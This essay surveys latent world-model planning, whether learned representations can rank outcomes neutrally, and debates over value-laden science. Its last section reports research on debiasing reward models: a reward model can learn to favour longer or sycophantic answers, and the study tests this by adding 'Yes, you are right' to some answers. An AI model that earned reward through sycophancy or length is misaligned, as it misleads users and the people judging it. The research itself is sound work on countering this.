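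For some factors the weight should not matter. If the robot cannot change the lamp, every outcome has the same error in brightness, which adds the same amount to every squared distance and leaves the ranking unchanged. *CF-JEPA* (2026) divides the code into one part for what a robot can control and another for what it cannot, so that information about distractions, such as coloured rectangles sliding along the edge of the picture, can go into the uncontrolled part.

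Trained encoders do not always keep uncontrollable factors separate from the others, and uncontrollable factors can then make goals harder to reach. *MotionJEPA* (2026) reports a test that replaced the plain backgrounds of four LeWorldModel tasks with a wood texture. The texture stayed fixed throughout each run, so no plan could affect it, but LeWorldModel still reached its goals much less often, particularly on Push-T and in Reacher, the task with a two-joint arm. This is probably because a fixed background is very easy to predict from one frame to the next, so training rewards the encoder for representing it. The formula above does not capture this problem because it assumes that each factor contributes to the distance separately.

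### Can a lossless encoder avoid the choice?

An engineer can use a lossless encoder, which keeps everything in the image, and then learn a separate test of how well an outcome matches the goal. Someone still has to choose how to weigh the factors, but that choice moves from the encoder to the test. This is a sensible design, because a later test can correct bad weights but cannot restore information that the encoder has discarded.

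The simplest test accepts only an exact match. It needs no weights, and every lossless encoder supports it equally well. But a planner can't use it to measure progress towards the goal, and it would reject every outcome, because no two photographs from a real camera are identical. Adding a tolerance fixes the second problem but requires weights again. An engineer who accepts errors of 1 centimetre in the cup's position and 10 per cent in the lamp's brightness has set the relative weights of position and brightness.

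Singh compared three goal tests on the same codes, changing only the quantity that the planner minimised and leaving the encoder and world model unchanged. A linear predictor could recover the dot's position from the codes almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.99, so the encoder had kept what the task required. The first test was the usual squared distance between codes. The second decoded a position from each code and measured the distance between the positions. The third used a small network, trained on recorded runs, to predict how many frames separated two images. The table shows how much larger each test's value was for pairs of positions on opposite sides of the wall than for pairs equally far apart in the same room, and how often the planner reached goals 100 steps away.

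| Goal test | Extra charge across the wall | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between codes | −4% | 26% |
| Distance between decoded positions | 0% | 88% |
| Predicted number of frames | 24% | 98% |

The third test was the best, although another measured position more accurately. It was the only one that accounted for walls, which can make two points that are close together a long walk apart. Travel time is clearly the better measure for a dot that has to use the doorway, but straight-line distance might be better for a loudspeaker that has to be heard in the next room. The codes are the same in either case, so we can't choose the test from the codes alone.

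The evidence comes from one simple environment, with 50 attempts for each test and one training run for each model. The ranking of the tests also changed with the weights that Maes and colleagues had released. With those weights, the position test reached 70 per cent of the distant goals, the frame test 34 per cent and the distance between codes 14 per cent. Singh attributes this to errors in that world model's predictions, which degrade a learned test more than a linear one. Singh also claims that models with more accurate predictions reached fewer distant goals, but the paper's figures do not quite show this. The model with the smallest prediction error reached 26 per cent of the goals, and a less accurate one reached 14 per cent.

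Replacing the straight-line distance can also help without any new network. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* proposes linking each training code to its nearest neighbours and measuring the shortest route along these links. With the farthest goals, this raised success from 27 to 95 per cent on TwoRoom and from 81 to at least 99 per cent on Reacher. It also beat the straight-line distance when the simulator supplied perfect predictions, so errors in the world model were not the only problem. But each link's length is still a Euclidean distance between codes, so if the code is (p, 10b), brightness still counts for ten times as much as position.

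A test that learns from recordings gets its weights from what happened in them. Suppose a robot needs 30 frames to slide a cup into place and one frame to flip a light switch. A test that predicts the number of frames will count a misplaced cup as a much larger error than a dark room, even if the owner cares more about the light. If nobody touched the switch in any recording, the test has no examples to show how much a change in brightness should count. Singh's version also averages the predictions for the two directions of travel. That is reasonable for a dot in a room, but a cup can fall off a table much faster than a robot can put it back.

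Other methods put the choice elsewhere. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) again keeps the encoder and world model fixed, and trains a small added network on the order of images in successful runs, assuming that later images are usually closer to completing the task. Someone has to decide which runs succeeded, and the network would learn something different depending on whether a run that ends with the cup in place and the lamp off counted as a success. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) proposes training the encoder so that the distance between codes matches the cost of reaching one state from another. The ranking then comes from the cost function, which someone has to write.

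The test could also learn its weights from people's judgements of whether two pictures show the same result, which would make it easy to see where the weights came from. If two photographs showed the cup in the same place but the lamp at different settings, the owner of the cup robot would call them a match, and the owner of the lighting robot would not. The two robots could share one lossless encoder, but each would need a separate test.

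## Could one representation be neutral after all?

Two codes can fit the same images and still rank outcomes differently, but trained encoders may not differ much in practice. If every capable encoder learned nearly the same distances, the choice of encoder would hardly matter, and one could argue that the shared distances reflect the world rather than anyone's preferences.

### The case from convergence

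*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) argues that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when their data and training objectives differ. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real objects, as networks see only photographs and captions of the world.

Their main measure of agreement, *mutual nearest neighbours*, compares which items two models treat as similar:

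1. Encode the same items with both models. To compare a vision model with a language model, give one the photographs and the other their captions.
2. For each item, list the ten items with the nearest codes in each model.
3. Find the share of items that appear on both lists, and average it over all the items.

Identical codes score 1. With 1,024 items, two unrelated models would score about 0.01.

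Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that models that did well on more of 19 classification tasks agreed more with each other. They then compared vision models with language models on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more it agreed with the vision models. The highest agreement score was only 0.16, and the researchers leave open whether this is strong agreement obscured by noise or poor agreement.

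They suggest three causes of convergence. Fewer codes can serve many tasks than can serve a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best code, and networks tend to prefer simple solutions. They also prove that convergence happens in an idealised world. In this world, a contrastive learner treats observations that occur close together in time as positive pairs. At the optimum, the dot product of the codes for observations a and b equals, up to a constant, their *pointwise mutual information*,

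log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ],

where P(a, b) is the probability that the two occur within a chosen time window. If every event has exactly one image and one caption, two images occur together exactly as often as their captions do. A vision model and a language model would therefore learn the same similarities.

The proof is persuasive about why models might agree, but the similarities they agree on still depend on the time window. Suppose that the cup's position and the lamp's brightness are Gaussian with variance one and drift at random, with correlations over t minutes of exp(−t/10) for position and exp(−t/4) for brightness. For two photographs taken t minutes apart, the formula contains the product of the two positions and the product of the two brightnesses, each multiplied by ρ/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is that factor's correlation. Position therefore has 2.5 times the weight of brightness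 at one minute and 5.1 times at ten minutes. Every model that used the same window would agree on these weights, but the weights would still depend on someone's choice of window.

### Neighbours and distances

Later tests have supported a narrower version of the hypothesis. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out that large models can appear to agree by chance for two reasons. Some measures of agreement rise with the number of coordinates in a code, even when the codes are unrelated. Deeper models also provide more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers usually report the score of the best-matching pair. To correct for both, they shuffled the captions among the photographs many times and counted only agreement beyond what shuffled data would usually give.

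After this correction, most of the trend disappeared on measures that compare all the similarities in a data set at once. On one such measure, the correlation between a language model's ability and its agreement with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. When agreement was measured by mutual nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. But the models did not agree on the distances between neighbours. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are near each other, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

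You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, found that the agreement extends beyond close neighbours. They linked all the items in each code by the shortest possible network, called a minimum spanning tree, and found that better models shared more of these links too. They then tested whether models also agreed on the lengths of the shared links. Each link counted as

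exp(−|ln(d₁/d₂)|/τ),

where d₁ and d₂ are its lengths in the two models, after rescaling, and a smaller τ makes the test stricter. The table shows how much of the original agreement remained, averaged over 204 pairs of vision and language models. The last column is a rough calculation of what would remain if the mismatches |ln(d₁/d₂)| followed an exponential distribution with mean 0.16.

| τ | Nearest neighbours | Spanning tree | Expected with a mean mismatch of 0.16 |
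|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% | 86% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% | 38% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% | 6% |

The fall to under 6 per cent could come from distances that typically differ by only 15 to 20 per cent. A mismatch of that size would reverse an agent's ranking of two outcomes only when they were almost equally far from the goal. However, the test covers only links that both models already share, which are a small minority. When You and colleagues made the test stricter, the advantage of larger models also shrank, so there is little sign that making models even larger will make the distances agree.

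Even the agreement on neighbours may be coarse. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with far more candidate neighbours in *Back into Plato's Cave*. The agreement score between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 with 1,024 candidates to 0.008 with 15 million. In a small collection, both models may match a photograph of a car with the only other car. In a large one, the vision model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make. The score stayed stable when the researchers enlarged the neighbourhoods in proportion to the collection, so the models do agree on broad categories. Longer captions raised the score, but only up to about 100 to 250 words.

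The same experiments contain better evidence for convergence among vision models, which matters more for goal images. Pairs of models that used the same type of input still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. On ImageNet photographs, the rank correlation between the distances in two vision models was about 0.95 within a family and 0.82 between DINOv2 and its successor, DINOv3. If the distances are roughly bell-shaped, a correlation of 0.82 means DINOv2 and DINOv3 disagree about 19 per cent of the time on which of two pairs of photographs is closer together. This is much less than the theorems allow. But ImageNet photographs usually show different objects, whereas a robot near its goal has to compare pictures of the same object in slightly different states.

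Other results are mixed. Koepke and colleagues found that recent language models no longer follow the original trend when ability is measured by reasoning benchmarks, although the trend partly continues on tests of ordinary language understanding. They also cite a 2025 study by Tjandrasuwita and colleagues in which agreement depended on how similar the types of input were and how much information they shared. *The Platonic Brain* (Waehner, Tagliazucchi and colleagues, 2026) compared models of brain recordings from six people watching a television series. Models whose codes were better for decoding features of the recordings agreed more with each other, but larger models did not consistently agree more. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) reports that selecting particular images can raise or lower the agreement between vision and language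 models, so the score also depends on the choice of test images.

### Would agreement be neutral?

Encoders can agree because they share a bias. If every laboratory trains its encoders with random colour changes, those encoders will tend to ignore colour, and their agreement will not help a robot that sets coloured lights. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proves a related result for linear autoencoders, simple networks that compress data and then reconstruct it, by showing that the training procedure determines whether distances agree from one run to the next. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often aim for human-like systems and favour designs that suit the available hardware, and that both could cause convergence. They also expect that systems built for a single narrow purpose might not converge.

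Shared image alterations cannot explain agreement between vision and language models, because cropping and recolouring don't apply to text. But people write captions, and they mention what they think is worth mentioning. They will probably include the cup and may well leave out the exact brightness of the lamp. Agreement with language could therefore partly reflect what interests people.

A shared distance would still be a good default, because engineers could test one set of weights thoroughly and two laboratories using the same goal image would get similar behaviour. But it could not suit both the robot that places cups and the robot that sets the lighting.

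### Natural latents

A different argument for neutrality is that the world favours some concepts. In *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025), Alice and Bob each model the same two observations, X₁ and X₂. They make identical predictions but may explain the observations with different hidden variables, or *latents*. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses.

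They call Alice's latent *natural* if it meets two conditions:

- *Mediation.* Once we know the latent, X₁ tells us nothing more about X₂. The latent accounts for everything the observations have in common.
- *Redundancy.* We can work out the latent from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

The temperature of a gas in equilibrium approximately meets both conditions. We can estimate the temperature from any sizeable portion of the gas, and once we know it, the detailed motion of molecules in one portion gives us almost no further information about a distant portion.

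The theorem assumes that Bob's latent also satisfies mediation. If Alice's latent is natural, Bob's must then determine it, because both observations contain the information in Alice's latent and Bob's accounts for everything they have in common. Two natural latents therefore always determine each other. Redundancy is also necessary for Alice to be sure of a translation. Bob could use X₁ as his latent, since knowing X₁ leaves nothing more for X₁ to reveal about X₂, or he could use X₂. Alice can be sure of a translation in both cases only if each observation alone determines her latent, which is the redundancy condition.

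The result also holds approximately. In one example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes the median, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often. She then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. Knowing the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the first median. According to the theorem, knowing the coin's bias then leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that median.

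This is a stronger argument for neutrality than agreement between networks, because it does not depend on how anyone trained a model. If Bob's concepts explain the same two observations, he has the information for Alice's natural latent whether or not he cares about it. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that people could therefore use words for natural latents and expect others to be able to translate them.

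But Alice and Bob must already agree on what the two observations are. If X₁ and X₂ are photographs that share only the cup's position, and each photograph reveals it, then position is a natural latent and brightness is not. A different choice of pairs can make brightness the natural latent instead, just as it can swap content and style in contrastive learning.

There may also be no natural latent. If the cup drifts between photographs, so that its two positions are jointly Gaussian with a correlation of 0.9, neither position determines any feature of the other exactly. Only a constant then satisfies redundancy, but it does not satisfy mediation. Some such cases may still have an approximate natural latent, but not all do.

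Even when a natural latent exists, the theorem determines what information it contains, but not its geometry. The position p and its cube p³ are equally natural, although they can rank outcomes differently. If the photographs share both position and brightness, any invertible mixture of the two is also a natural latent. The theorem also does not identify which latents matter for a goal. A scratch visible in only one of two photographs fails the redundancy condition, but it may be what a quality inspector is looking for.

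### Ugly ducklings and luggage

Convergence and natural latents suggest that some similarities are more real than others. But two older arguments give reason to doubt that similarity can exist without a choice of what to compare.

The physicist Satosi Watanabe (1969) set out the *ugly duckling theorem* in *Knowing and Guessing*. Suppose we judge how similar two objects are by counting the properties they share, and treat properties as the same if they apply to the same objects. For n distinguishable objects, each property then corresponds to one of 2ⁿ groups. Any two objects are both in exactly 2ⁿ⁻² of these groups. With two swans and a duckling, there are eight groups, and each pair is in two of them: the group of just that pair and the group of all three birds. By this count, the duckling is as similar to a swan as the swans are to each other.

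Four photographs of the cup and the lamp show how little it takes to remove the differences in similarity.

| Photograph | Cup on the left | Lamp bright | Cup on the left exactly when the lamp is bright |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes |
| B | yes | no | no |
| C | no | yes | no |
| D | no | no | yes |

If we count only the first two properties, A matches B on one and D on neither. If we add the third, every pair matches on exactly one. The third property is the same kind of mixture that makes a two-state lamp impossible to identify from unlabelled photographs.

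One could object that the third property is artificial and should count for less. Watanabe would agree that some properties should count for more. He concluded that classification requires us to weight properties, and that the weights do not come from logic. The theorem therefore does not refute Huh and colleagues or Wentworth and Lorell, who can take the weights from facts about which observations occur together or repeat the same information. It does show that an encoder cannot avoid weights by treating all properties equally, because all pairs of objects would then be equally similar.

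The philosopher Nelson Goodman (1972) argued in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* that a statement of similarity is incomplete until we know in what respect the things are similar. His example is luggage at an airport. A spectator may notice shape and colour, the pilot cares about weight, and passengers care about destination and owner. Which suitcases are most alike depends on who is comparing them and why. Even if a thousand spectators agreed about which suitcases look alike, their agreement would not help the pilot, who needs to know the weights to balance the aircraft.

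Goodman's argument allows for objective facts. Once we decide to compare suitcases by weight, whether two of them weigh the same has a factual answer. Likewise, one outcome really is closer to the goal than another once someone specifies that the cup's position matters and the lamp's brightness does not. We choose which respects to compare and how much each one counts.

### Is a biased encoder value-laden?

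A preference can make an encoder non-neutral without expressing a view about what is good. A *technical preference* is a reason for choosing one method over another, such as easier calculations, speed or fit to the data. VAE designers had a preference of this kind when they chose separate noise for each coordinate. An *evaluative preference* ranks outcomes as better or worse, such as treating a misplaced cup as worse than a dim room. Technical preferences can affect how an encoder weighs outcomes, but they do not by themselves show that anyone has judged those outcomes.

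Philosophers of science have debated a similar distinction. According to the *value-free ideal*, social and ethical values may influence what scientists study and how people use the results, but not which hypotheses scientists accept. Richard Rudner (1953) challenged this ideal in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one may be wrong. Philosophers call this possibility *inductive risk*. The scientist therefore has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and Rudner argued that this decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, we should demand more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

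Heather Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) extended the argument to earlier stages of research. In her example, pathologists examined the same liver slides from rats exposed to dioxin and disagreed about which showed tumours. Counting borderline slides as tumours risks unnecessary regulation, while leaving them out risks harm to public health. Values can therefore matter even when scientists are only describing the data. Encoders also work at this stage, since they turn an image into a description before anyone uses it to make a decision. Random alterations that remove faint spots from medical scans, for example, would make a later classifier more likely to miss a disease.

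Douglas's argument applies where people should consider how errors affect the world outside research. It does not show that every choice in designing an encoder is an ethical one. If two optimisers produce encoders with the same errors and distances, choosing the faster optimiser is a purely technical decision.

Richard Jeffrey (1956) defended value-free science in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* by arguing that scientists do not need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report probabilities and let others decide what to do. Rudner had anticipated this reply and objected that a scientist who reports a probability must first accept that it is correct. Gregor Betz's *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (2013) answers that scientists can hedge their statements until no reasonable person would doubt them, for instance by giving a range instead of a single figure.

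The closest equivalent for an encoder would be a lossless code with no recommended distance, so each user would have to supply the weights. This is a reasonable ideal for someone who publishes an encoder, but a user who never chooses weights will probably default to Euclidean distance, and an agent that pursues a goal still needs weights.

This suggests a middle position, in which an encoder becomes value-laden when its distances are used as an objective. If a photographer uses the code (p, 10b) to arrange an archive, the large weight on brightness only affects which pictures appear next to each other. But if a robot minimises distance in the same code, the weight determines which of two outcomes someone gets, as in the earlier calculations.

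The boundary is not sharp, because arranging pictures can also affect people. A distance used to decide which job applicants resemble past employees can do harm without any robot. It is therefore more accurate to call a particular use of an encoder value-laden than the encoder itself. Such a use also doesn't show that somebody's view of what matters determined the weights. If brightness has a large weight because the lamp rarely changed during training, the weight is an accident. People can still judge the resulting behaviour good or bad, and an engineer who knows about the weight and keeps it is responsible for that decision.

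### Naming what should not count

Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) try to make one such choice explicit in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*. A *reward model* learns from people's choices between pairs of answers, then scores a language model's answers. Developers train the language model to earn higher scores. The reward model can learn the wrong lesson from people's choices, for instance that longer answers are better or that agreeing with the user is good.

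The method requires someone to name a *surrogate* S, an observable sign of what should not count, such as an answer's length. It assumes that hidden factors generate each prompt and answer, and divides them into *spurious* factors, which depend on S, and the rest, which are independent of S. Training has two stages:

1. Train a VAE whose prior depends on S, and divide its code into a spurious part and a remainder. An added penalty discourages any dependence between the remainder and S.
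2. Train the reward model on the remainder alone, using people's choices between answers.

S therefore has the same role as the list of alterations in contrastive learning, but here the developer has to state what the code should ignore. The developer of an app that writes summaries should not choose length as S, because length is part of what users want.

The main theorem states that the remainder contains all the information in the non-spurious factors and nothing else. It assumes an invertible decoder and requires every event that depends on the spurious factors to have different probabilities for at least two values of S. Taken literally, this requirement fails in simple cases. Suppose an answer's quality is independent of its length, and consider the event that the answer is either short and above median quality or long and below it. This event depends on length, but its probability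 is one half for every value of S.

The failure matters because it lets other codes fit the data. If quality consists of two independent standard Gaussian factors, a code could rotate them by an angle that depends on length, as in the earlier counterexample with paired photographs. Lengthening an answer without changing its quality would then change the code. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee a good code, although training might still find one.

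A second theorem replaces the surrogate with several human labellers. It assumes that each labeller's reward is a weighted sum of some of the factors, and that the factors and weights vary enough. The data then determine the information in the factors that all the labellers use. If one labeller uses factors 1 to 4 and another uses factors 3 to 5, the method can recover factors 3 and 4 as a block. To conclude that this block contains exactly the genuine factors, Ng and colleagues assume that every labeller uses all the genuine factors and that no spurious factor influences every labeller. They acknowledge that a spurious factor used by every labeller would be indistinguishable from a genuine one. If all the labellers preferred long answers, the method would treat length as genuine, and it would omit a concern that only one labeller had.

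The experiments tested only the version with a known surrogate. On simulated data, the average R² between the true and recovered factors was 0.83. To test sycophancy, the researchers added "Yes, you are right" to some answers, so that agreement usually went with correctness in training but less often in testing. The second test used shoe reviews, and its training examples linked colour with positive reviews and size with negative ones. The table shows the lowest accuracy as the strength of these links varied in the test data.

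| Reward model | Sycophancy | Shoe reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Ng and colleagues' method | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Earlier method with an invariance penalty | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Ordinary reward model | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Random scores | 0.49 | 0.49 |

The method was clearly more robust than the alternatives, though its worst results were not far above chance. The tests also used small language models and biases that the researchers had created. In a further test on the shoe reviews, a reward model that received the whole VAE code, including the spurious part, had a worst-case accuracy of 0.55, compared with 0.31 for the ordinary model. Most of the improvement therefore came from using the VAE code, and discarding the spurious part added only 0.05. Discarding it had a larger effect on a direct measure of bias, which fell from 0.42 to 0.15.
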